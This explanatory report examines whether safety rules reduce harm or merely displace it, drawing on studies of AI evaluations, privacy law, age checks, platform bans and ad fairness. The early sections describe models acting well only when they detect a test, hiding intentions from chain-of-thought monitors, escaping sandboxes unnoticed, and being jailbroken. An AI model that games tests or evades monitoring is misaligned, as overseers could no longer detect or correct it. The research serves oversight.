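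Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score, and the direction seems to depend on what behavior the model predicts the tester wants. If safety training teaches a model to behave well only when it recognizes a test, harm in real use stays as high as before but is no longer counted, like the crimes that Campbell's police departments did not record. Developers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. Unannounced tests are another option.

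### Penalizing what a model writes while it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers use a second model to check this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for such signs during training can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor flags 80 of them. After training with the penalty, the model cheats in 90 runs and the monitor flags 10. Flagged cheating has fallen by 70 runs and unflagged cheating has risen by 60, from 20 to 80, so the displacement rate is 60/70, or about 86%. The model cheats slightly less, but developers have lost most of their ability to catch it. Unlike the harm in untested languages, the additional unflagged cheating results from the training.

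The damage may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) worked with three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. They rewarded each model for writing reasoning that carried information about its output, without using a monitor to score it. All three became easier to monitor.

Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative for reasons unrelated to penalties. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

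A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. When told to break out of weak simulated environments, recent models more often escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In 96% of runs of one pre-release evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

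AISI gave the models explicit instructions in these experiments and did not estimate how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

Research suggests that the decline comes mainly from general progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both give a model more control over what its reasoning reveals. Some of the decline would therefore happen even if no developer penalized visible reasoning, so a regulator should not count all of it as displacement.

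*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that overseeing models by reading their chain of thought might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect this oversight. By September 2026, safety researchers were arguing that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A rule that scored only the visible text would reward a model for putting less of its reasoning there.

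### Whether safeguards make misuse harder

Even if harm escapes the tests, defenders of safety thresholds can argue that misuse now takes more effort. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute regularly look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published at the end of 2025. The testers still eventually got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

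The need for several hours of expert work will deter people with little skill or patience, even if it does not stop a determined group. The improvement also applies to attacks that skilled people devise as they go, so developers could not have achieved it just by preparing models for a list of test questions. Together with the smaller gap between languages, this improvement is good evidence that safeguards have reduced some risks rather than just moving them.

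The 40-fold figure is weaker evidence for legal thresholds. The companies may have improved their safeguards because of their own policies, AISI's advice or fear of a scandal. The government also found that protection varies between companies, so a person who gives up on a well-defended model could turn to a weaker one. The figure would not fall if that happened, because it measures the difficulty of attacking one company's system.

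### Scoring the whole answer

Some of these problems arise because a refusal rate counts every refusal as a success, whatever the user needed. A question about mixing household chemicals might come from a poisoner or a worried parent, and a good answer could explain which products to keep apart without giving instructions for making a toxic gas. OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. It rewarded the model for answers that were as useful as possible within safety limits, instead of training it to decide whether to refuse.

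Combining safety and usefulness into one number can hide a trade-off. The study that tested R2D used an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses (recall) with the share of its refusals that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, a model exactly at China's two limits refuses 285 harmful and 15 harmless ones. Its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.95. A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones has a slightly higher F1 score, 0.952, even though it refuses twice as many harmless requests and would fail the Chinese test. A model that refuses everything scores 0.67. Separate limits prevent a developer from offsetting poor results on one type of request with good results on the other.

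The Chinese standard already judges whole answers to some extent. It requires 90% of sampled answers to be free of listed risks, based on their content and regardless of whether the model refused. For services such as medical information and psychological counseling, the listed risks include content that is not grossly wrong but cannot help the user.

Reading the whole answer can also show when a model is safe only by accident. In the *RedVox* tests, GPT-realtime2 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses of any speech model, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. A more capable version of the model might understand those requests and answer them.

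Judging whether answers are harmful is harder than counting refusals. The two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used gave very similar results for over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful answers. A developer allowed to choose its own judge could therefore improve its safety score without changing its model's answers.

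## What people and companies did after privacy and content rules took effect

When a rule blocks something people want, some give up, some find a way around the block, and others go to a service that does not comply. Researchers can estimate how many people do each by studying natural experiments, in which a rule takes effect in some places but not in others.

### Comparing places with and without a rule

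Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in places with the rule, then subtract the change over the same period in places without it:

effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose the average website in the EU had 20 trackers (pieces of code that collect data about visitors) before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and 23 afterward, while the average elsewhere went from 20 to 27. EU sites would probably also have reached 27 without the law, so its estimated effect is 3 − 7 = −4 trackers per site. Someone who looked only at the EU figures might instead conclude that the law had increased tracking.

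*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) found that trackers kept increasing on both EU and non-EU sites, but much more slowly on EU ones. The average EU site had about four fewer trackers than expected without the law, a reduction of 14.79%. It had about one fewer each for content delivery, hosting, analytics and social media, and almost no fewer for advertising. About half of the reduction was therefore in trackers that the study classed as essential to running a site. The law also reduced the use of highly invasive trackers, which was a real improvement.

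The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the rule took effect. The rule can also affect the comparison group, for instance if a company applies its EU privacy settings worldwide. This makes the effect look smaller than it was.

A displacement rate needs two such estimates, one for measured harm and one for unmeasured harm.

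### Opting out of tracking under the GDPR

The GDPR requires many companies to get people's consent before tracking them. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied what happened when people could refuse, using data from a company that works with travel-booking sites. The company predicts whether each visitor will buy something and shows advertisements for rival sites to those who seem unlikely to buy. It recognizes returning visitors through cookies, small files stored in a person's browser. If someone refuses consent, the company no longer receives data about that person.

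The study compared travel sites in five countries then in the EU (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK) with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. The GDPR reduced the number of cookies the company observed by about 12.5% and the number of searches it recorded by 10.7%. The remaining cookies were easier to follow. Before the law, the company saw 5.97% of one week's cookies again four weeks later. The law raised this share by about half a percentage point, or roughly 8%.

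Aridor and colleagues give two reasons. First, some people had already been protecting their privacy by deleting or blocking cookies. The company gave them a new cookie on each visit and counted them as new people, so the data contained many false visitors who seemed to search once and never return. Once these people could refuse consent, the false visitors disappeared from the data. Second, people may be more willing to give consent to sites they trust and use often, which leaves a higher proportion of regular visitors. A statistical model of search histories at one large site supported both explanations.

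The first reason can raise the average without making anyone easier to track. Suppose 90 people each keep one cookie and another person deletes theirs after each of ten searches, so the company sees 100 cookies. If nine of the 90 people return after four weeks, 9% of the cookies persist. When the person who deletes them opts out, the company sees 90 cookies and the same nine people return, so the share rises to 10%.

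The loss of 12.5% of cookies could account for the whole increase in the average. If none of the missing cookies would have reappeared, removing them would raise the average by about 14% (1 ÷ 0.875), more than the 8% the study found. The number of cookies the company saw again after four weeks probably fell by about 5%, since 0.875 × 1.08 is about 0.95. The study therefore does not show that more people were tracked for a month, or that any particular person was tracked for longer.

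The people who stayed may still have become easier to predict. False visitors who disappeared after one search looked just like real customers starting a search, which made the company's predictions about real customers worse. Advertisers had a similar problem. If five people click on an advertisement and three of them buy, but one buyer blocks cookies, the advertiser can link only two purchases to the five clicks. If that buyer instead opts out and never sees the advertisement, the advertiser counts two purchases from four clicks, so each click looks more valuable. Advertisers raised their average bids for the remaining consumers, and the overall fall in advertising revenue was not statistically significant. The company's predictions did not become significantly worse after the law, and further analysis suggested that they should improve in the long run.

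As in the privacy onion effect, some people's departure changed how exposed the others were. Whether this counts as displaced harm depends on what companies do with the data. Aridor and colleagues thought the people who remained had probably benefited so far, because they saw more relevant advertisements, but that companies could later use the same data to charge them higher prices. Those who opted out did gain privacy, because when they only deleted cookies, the company still received their searches in fragments.

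The study covers one industry for about two months after the law took effect. Some sites had not yet complied, and the researchers could observe only the fall in cookies, not the refusals themselves. The effect may also have changed later. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) cites research on content publishers in which tracking on EU sites fell at first and bounced back several months after the GDPR took effect.

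Companies can also meet a consent requirement by getting better at obtaining consent. The same paper describes a study by De Matos and Adjerid of different ways of asking for consent under the GDPR. Asking reduced the share of customers who gave no consent from 43% to 28%. Customers may have understood the choice better than before, in which case the law was working as intended. But a regulator who hoped consent rules would reduce the use of personal data would have been disappointed.

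Some activity may have moved to larger companies. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) followed 6,387 websites and estimated that the law reduced weekly visits by 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months. The smallest sites lost the most, while nearly a quarter of all sites gained visits. Aridor and colleagues cite two other studies in which the GDPR increased the market share of the largest tracking companies, particularly Google and Facebook. It is unclear whether people are worse off when one large company holds their data instead of several small ones, because fewer companies can leak the data but the large one can combine more of it.

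### Age checks on pornography sites

The best estimate of how much online activity a rule moves comes from laws meant to keep children off pornography sites. Since 2023, twenty-five US states have required sites where a substantial share of the content is pornographic, usually at least a third, to verify that visitors are 18 or older. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone, including adults, in almost all of these states. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, mostly ignored the laws because states struggled to enforce them against foreign companies.

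Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from January 2022 to December 2024 for 554,866 phones, tablets and computers whose owners had agreed to be tracked by the measurement company Comscore. Laws took effect on different dates in the 15 states they studied. For each state, they compared devices there with devices in states where Pornhub was still available, from 16 weeks before Pornhub was blocked to eight weeks after. Because the dates differed, an unusual month could distort the results for one state but would be unlikely to distort them for all 15.

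People in a state where Pornhub is blocked can still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server in another state or country and makes them appear to be there. Most traffic data would count these visits in the wrong place. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's home area, so the researchers could still see the visits, although they could not see whether a device was using a VPN.

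Before the laws, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. The table shows what happened to that time in the second month after the block.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Hours out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | About 50 |
| It stayed on complying sites, mostly through VPNs according to the researchers | 1.41 | About 30 |
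| It moved to sites that did not comply | 0.49 | About 10 |
| People stopped spending it on these sites | 0.49 | About 10 |

The first 50 hours reflect a gap in enforcement, not displacement, because the laws did not put them there. The other 50 hours were on sites that complied, and 40 of those continued, 30 through VPNs and ten on other sites. The displacement rate is therefore 40/50, or 80%. If a state judged its law by the time that visitors with local internet addresses spent on complying sites without an age check, it would see almost all 50 hours disappear and miss the 40 that continued.

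The displacement rate depends on how viewing is measured. If the state could count all of its residents' time on complying sites, as Comscore can, it would see a fall of only 20 hours. Ten of those hours moved to other sites, so the displacement rate would be 50%. People's behavior is the same in both calculations, and total viewing falls by ten hours.

The VPN figure is the least certain of the four, because Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained on complying sites as VPN use. Time spent on Pornhub fell by 54%, and some of the remaining 46% could come from people who saw only the block notice, or from devices assigned to the wrong state. The researchers give good reasons to think these errors were small, and the estimate changed little when they left out areas that straddled state borders.

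The other complying sites are a bigger problem. They accounted for 0.99 of the 2.39 minutes on complying sites, but only about 0.22 minutes of the estimated fall. More than half of the time attributed to VPNs was therefore on these sites, some of which let adults in after an age check. Brown and colleagues count lawful use after an age check as circumvention and argue that there was little of it. If all the remaining time on these sites was lawful, circumvention would account for about 14 hours in every 100 instead of 30. The true figure is probably between the two.

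Total time on adult sites, including more than 200,000 smaller ones, fell by about 8%. The researchers found no sign that people had moved to obscure sites, which might have had worse content or security. The laws do not cover TikTok, Reddit and X, which carry some adult content. The combined increase in time on these three was less than half of the time people had stopped spending on adult sites, though the estimates were imprecise.

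### What time spent cannot show about harm

The laws aim to protect children, but Comscore's panel contains only adults, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about teenagers. They found conflicting signs, neither strong enough to be conclusive. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in homes with children, which could mean that children who shared a family computer were giving up.

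Time spent also doesn't measure harm. An adult who uses a VPN to watch legal videos may not have been harmed in the first place, and may now have the cost and inconvenience of the VPN. Ten hours less viewing by adults could be a benefit, a loss or neither, and the study does not assess which. If the law is meant only to protect children, the 80% figure measures how well adults got around a restriction that was not aimed at them.

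Teenagers may also have other places to watch pornography. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of teenagers who intentionally watch pornography, in which 44% watched it weekly on pornography sites and 38% did so on social media. A study of whether the laws protect children would need to measure viewing on both.

The panel also misses private browsing, which many people probably use for adult sites. Private browsing does not get around the block, because it does not hide a device's location from websites. But people who use it may know more about VPNs than other people, in which case the study would underestimate circumvention. Computers make up 87% of the panel, while Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. The reduction in total time was larger in the second month than in the first, but the comparison stops after eight weeks, so the study cannot show whether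 the reduction continued to grow.

Age checks can also create other harms. Adults who comply may have to give their identity documents to a website or a verification company. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main side effects the loss of privacy and anonymity and the exclusion of people whom the checks wrongly reject. A state that counted only visits to pornography sites would miss these harms.

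### What people searched for

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws through Google searches. They compared each state that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without one, chosen to closely match that state's searches before the law. If the two then diverge, the law is the likely cause. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main non-complying site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPN services by 23.6%. The team registered its plan in advance and found similar results under many different assumptions.

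The 51% fall in searches for the complying site and the 48.1% rise for the non-complying site don't show that almost everyone switched, because each percentage has a different starting point. If both sites began with 100 searches, the complying site lost 51 and the other gained about 48, so the displacement rate (the gain divided by the loss) is 94%. If the non-complying site began with only 50 searches, it gained about 24 and the rate is 47%. Google publishes relative search interest instead of counts, so these data show the direction of a change better than its size.

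VPNs distort the search data too. Google assigns searches to a state by internet address, so a search made in Texas through a VPN server in California counts as Californian. Some of the 51% fall may therefore reflect people who were still looking for the site. But the results broadly agree with the browsing records, in which time on Pornhub fell by 54%. Lang and colleagues also concluded that total consumption had probably fallen.

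Brown and colleagues describe a 2026 working paper by Agarwal and colleagues that used website traffic from five states with age-check laws and ten without. Visits moved from complying to non-complying sites, and total visits to 24 popular sites fell. Another working paper, by Madio and colleagues, found that some Pornhub visitors moved to competitors after the site removed all videos from unverified uploaders. No law had changed, but a newspaper column about child abuse on the site had preceded the removal. In Australia, which barred children under 16 from social media in December 2025, teenagers have told researchers that they use VPNs to get around the ban.

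### Banning online communities

When a platform bans a group instead of a type of content, the group may move together to a site with no moderators. Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, has banned many communities. A 2017 study of its 2015 bans by Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that members of the banned forums who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterward. This is evidence that the hate speech did not move to other parts of Reddit, but the study did not follow the people who left.

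*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two Reddit communities whose leaders had organized a move to a new website. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women and society for their lack of relationships, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers collected posts for 120 days before and after each move.

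| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on Reddit in the 120 days before | 2,954,705 | 358,053 |
| Posts on the new site in the 120 days after | 2,670,797 | 410,903 |
| People posting on Reddit | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Estimated drop in daily posts at the move, as a share of the earlier average | 55% | 73% |

The totals in the first two rows show 10% fewer posts in one community and 15% more in the other, while the estimates in the last row show large drops in both. They differ because they compare different things. For the estimates, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted one straight line to the daily posts before the move and another to those after it, leaving out 15 days on each side, and measured the gap between the lines on the day of the move. The number of active users in r/Incels had been rising, so the estimate compares the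 new site with the level the community was heading towards, not with its average over the previous four months. Activity on the site that replaced r/The_Donald rose sharply after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which increased the total for reasons unrelated to Reddit's decision.

If every post did equal harm, the displacement rates would be about 90% and 115% based on the totals, and much lower based on the fitted lines. The fitted lines are probably the better guide to the moves' immediate effect. But there were no comparison communities that Reddit left alone, so the estimates assume that the earlier trends would have continued.

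The fall in the number of people is clearer. Compared with the old communities, the new sites had about half as many people posting in one case and an eighth as many in the other, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Most of those who moved had already posted a lot. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 members of the first community and 286 of the second who kept the same username, and compared each person's posts before and after the move. On average, they posted about 43% less in the first community and 31% less in the second. This is evidence against the fear that a ban makes committed members more active, although people who changed their usernames might have behaved differently.

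After the move, former members of r/The_Donald became more hostile when they wrote about groups they disliked, such as Democrats and leftists. Among posts that mentioned these groups, the share that an automated classifier rated as toxic rose immediately by about 42% and then slowly declined. The tone of posts in the Incel community did not change significantly.

Because the toxic share rose 42%, the number of toxic posts of this kind fell only if the total number of such posts fell by more than about 30% (1 ÷ 1.42 is 0.70). The community produced fewer toxic posts of this kind if the 55% estimate is right, and possibly more if the 10% difference in totals is closer to the truth. Words referring to the disliked groups also became less common after the move, which makes an increase less likely. A post on a separate website also reaches fewer outsiders than one on Reddit, though members could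 still use the site to organize harassment elsewhere, which the study did not measure.

Facebook's removal of hate groups' leaders is further evidence against full displacement. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, two researchers at Meta, used difference-in-differences to track the groups' audiences after six such removals. On average, the audiences saw and produced less hateful content afterward. The people closest to the leaders reacted with a brief backlash but became less engaged over time. The study covers only Facebook, so it shows that the harm did not simply move to other accounts there, but not how much moved to other services.

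The evidence from bans is more encouraging than that from age checks, probably because people lose more by leaving a community. Someone who switches video sites loses very little, but a forum is worth less to each member if the others do not move too, so each person who stays gives others a reason to stay.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the law, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

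The natural compliance metric is the share of valid removal requests that a platform meets on time. The National Law Review explains that the time limit starts when the platform receives a valid request, which must include contact details and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The metric therefore leaves out images that nobody has reported, however many people have seen them, and any time an image spent online before the request.

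This metric leaves out several kinds of harm. For example, someone with an AI tool can make a new image as soon as the platform removes the old one. The new image is not an identical copy, so the victim has to find it and send another request. Suppose a platform removes 100 reported images within two days, and the people who posted them upload 80 altered versions that the victims never find. The platform has met every request on time, but the displacement rate is 80% if the new images do as much damage as the old ones. Users cause this displacement, unlike in Burnat and Davidson's model, where the platform switched between versions of a post.

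Images can also move to places where victims cannot find them. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many circulate through disappearing messages in private groups, or on sites that are unlikely to remove them. The removal rule exempts email services.

The deadline could harm other people too. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, argued in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the law encourages platforms to remove images without checking whether the requests are valid. Platforms risk a fine if they wrongly leave an image up but are protected from liability if they take down a lawful one. The law does not require an appeal process or penalize false requests. Pfefferkorn was particularly concerned about sex workers, transgender people and critics of the government, whose lawful posts other people might report. She also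 thought the law could do a lot of good, because victims often fear that the images will appear whenever someone searches for their name.

### Early results

An experiment from before the law suggests that a legal duty can make platforms act much faster. In 2024, researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people on X. They reported half as nonconsensual nudity under X's own policy and half as copyright violations under federal law. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the other 25 within three weeks, according to Techopedia. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes the study, which University of Michigan researchers co-wrote.

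The result shows that X could remove such images quickly and did so when it had a legal reason to. This is good evidence that a deadline can reduce the time an image stays on one platform. But the images didn't show real people, and nobody was trying to keep them online, so the experiment could not show whether a person determined to hurt someone would post such images elsewhere.

Evidence from after the deadline is much more limited. Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms between May 12 and May 19, 2026, and found some way to report fake intimate images on all but one, Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. Indicator did not check whether platforms removed the images people reported.

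The law does not require platforms to publish removal figures. Pfefferkorn urged them to publish figures voluntarily, including how many requests they receive and reject, how long removal takes and how many images they later restore. The number of restored images would help show whether the deadline was causing wrongful removals. None of these figures would show how many images had moved to another service, since each platform would report only on itself.

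The FTC has relied partly on complaints from the public. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) asked people to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours. Complaints can identify platforms that break the rule, but victims cannot complain about an altered copy they don't know exists. A rise in complaints could also mean that more people had heard of the complaint site.

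US authorities have also acted against some of the sites that images might move to. In May, the FTC sent warnings to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to make a clothed person appear naked, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In the letters, FTC staff said they had reason to believe each site was breaking the law. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Closing such sites makes it harder to move the images elsewhere, unless new sites replace them just as quickly.

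To find out whether the Act displaces harm, researchers would need to follow a sample of images, including altered versions, across several services from before the deadline to after it. Comparing states, which worked for age checks, would not work here because the Act took effect nationwide on the same day. Researchers could compare American victims with victims in countries that have no such rule, but platforms often remove an image for everyone, so victims in those countries might benefit too.

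### Grok and rules for image tools

One approach is to remove images after someone posts them, and another is to stop AI tools from making them. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Because Grok works inside X, many of the results were public. Musk eventually said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences. Police have since arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with it, in some cases after reports from X, and a number of people have sued the company, according to Techdirt.

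Many of these pictures fall outside the 48-hour rule. Pfefferkorn noted that an image of someone in a bikini does not meet the Act's definition of intimate imagery, though platforms may remove it under their own policies. If a tool refused to produce nudity but still put people in bikinis without their consent, some users would probably make bikini images instead, replacing images the law covers with humiliating ones it doesn't. The bikini images may do less damage, so the displacement rate could be well below 100% even if every user switched.

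Restrictions on an AI tool can also move its use between products. xAI offers Grok both inside X and as a separate app. If a company blocks a kind of image editing on its social network but not in its app, the count of those images made on the network will fall even if users make the same images in the app and post them elsewhere. The difference in restrictions would show that users could easily switch, but not that they did.

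Minnesota has tried to avoid this problem by banning the technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thought the company was probably right because the law was so broad that it would also restrict lawful speech. Banning a whole technology leaves fewer ways to move the harm elsewhere than regulating one product, but it is also more likely to prohibit harmless uses.

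## A field experiment on Meta's housing-ad settlement

Facebook ads have a comparison group, which the Take It Down Act lacks. Meta applies a fairness correction to housing ads but not to most other ads, and advertisers declare each ad's category. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without the correction and compared who saw them.

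### The 2022 settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then pick who in that audience sees the ad. An ad targeted equally at men and women can still reach mostly men if the algorithms predict that men are more likely to click on it.

The US Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its targeting tools and delivery algorithms discriminated in housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's page on the case. It also gave up a targeting tool for housing ads, which include ads for mortgages and homeowner's insurance. Finally, it agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which adjusts delivery by sex and estimated race.

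The system works with impressions. An impression is one showing of an ad, so a person who sees an ad five times accounts for five impressions. The ad's reach is the number of different people who see it. For each ad, Meta compares the share of impressions that each group received with the share it was eligible to receive:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

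Suppose men and women are each eligible for half of an ad's impressions, but men receive 40% and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline. For race, the sum has four terms, one each for African American, Hispanic, white and other users.

To set the baseline, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) weights each person in the target audience by the number of ads of any kind that Meta showed them in the previous 30 days, instead of counting everyone equally. If an audience contains 100 men who each saw 500 ads and 100 women who each saw 1,000, the men's eligible share is one-third. Giving each sex half of the impressions would then produce a variance of about 17%. The weighting has a practical reason, since Meta can show an ad only to people who are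 using its platforms, but it makes the target depend on how much each group uses them.

A second measure, coverage, is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets that rose in three stages. By April 2023, Meta had to keep race variance within 10% for 72.2% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions, rising to 81.0% by the end of that year. The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower, and ads with fewer than 300 had no targets.

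### How Meta changes who sees an ad

Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an automated auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta choose the bids. Suppose Meta bids 2 for an ad, predicts a 5% chance of a click and gives the ad a quality score of 0.02. The total value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the ad loses to a rival worth 0.13. If the Variance Reduction System raises the bid by 30%, to 2.6, the total becomes 0.15 and the ad wins. The system can also lower bids for people in a group that has received too many impressions.

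The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the latest measurement of the ad's variance and a numerical summary of the person, but not the person's race or sex. It has learned from past data whether a higher or lower bid is likely to help. Meta measures variance by sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes. It adds random noise to the race totals to protect privacy. Advertisers do not see how the system changed their bids or what the changes cost them.

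### What the outside reviewer sees

Every four months, Meta reported its coverage to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. For housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the table compares the targets with the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in October, and in its earlier report from June.

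| Requirement | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex variance at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex variance at most 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race variance at most 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It verified compliance in each of the first five reporting periods, which began in January 2023. It did not have data on individual users, so it tested earlier steps, such as estimating race, on 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads.

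The review did find that in early 2024, Meta left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged under another special category, such as jobs or credit. Meta still met every target when Guidehouse added these ads.

Meta's totals for each ad included impressions by group but not reach or cost. The settlement let the reviewer, Guidehouse, ask for anything else it considered necessary to verify compliance, but compliance did not depend on reach or cost. Guidehouse could therefore do its job correctly without learning whether fewer people were seeing housing ads. It also ran no test ads, so it had little way to check whether Meta's totals were accurate.

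### Counting impressions instead of people

Imana and colleagues found three gaps in the settlement's terms. One is that the terms count impressions rather than people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would receive half of the impressions. If men and women also each made up half of the eligible audience, the variance would be zero. Counting people reached would give a variance of 49%, since 100 of the 101 viewers are men.

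The terms permit this, but the researchers did not find Meta doing it. Extreme repetition would annoy users and waste advertisers' money, so Meta has reasons to avoid it. Milder repetition could still make an ad's audience look more balanced than it is. The researchers recommend calculating variance from reach, which Meta already reports to advertisers.

### Counting every ad equally

Coverage also counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. The 81% target allows Meta to leave 19% of ads outside the limit, and the settlement does not specify which ones.

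To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analyzed about 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024 and received a total of 1.3 billion impressions. A few ads accounted for most of those impressions. Exempting the 19% of ads with the most impressions would leave 78.9% of impressions uncovered, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random. Under the stricter limit of 5%, which applies to only 61% of ads, exempting the largest 39% would leave 90.3% uncovered.

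These percentages describe a worst case and assume that impressions are spread among housing ads much as they are among political ads. They are not evidence that Meta exempted large advertisers. In Guidehouse's figures for May to August 2024, ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than smaller ones. Race variance was within 10% for 85.5% of them, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300 impressions. Random variation could explain the difference, because it affects small ads more, and the figures do not separate an ad with 2,000 impressions from one with two million. Guidehouse had each ad's impression count, so it could have calculated the share of impressions that fell within the limits.

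### The experiment

The third gap is that Meta may balance an ad's audience by showing the ad to fewer people, which is leveling down. The experiment tested whether this happened.

Imana and colleagues turned the system on by declaring an ad to be about housing. Leaving real housing ads undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six ads for other things and declared some copies as housing. One ad was for a hair product that they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, and another was for golf. Two were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product.

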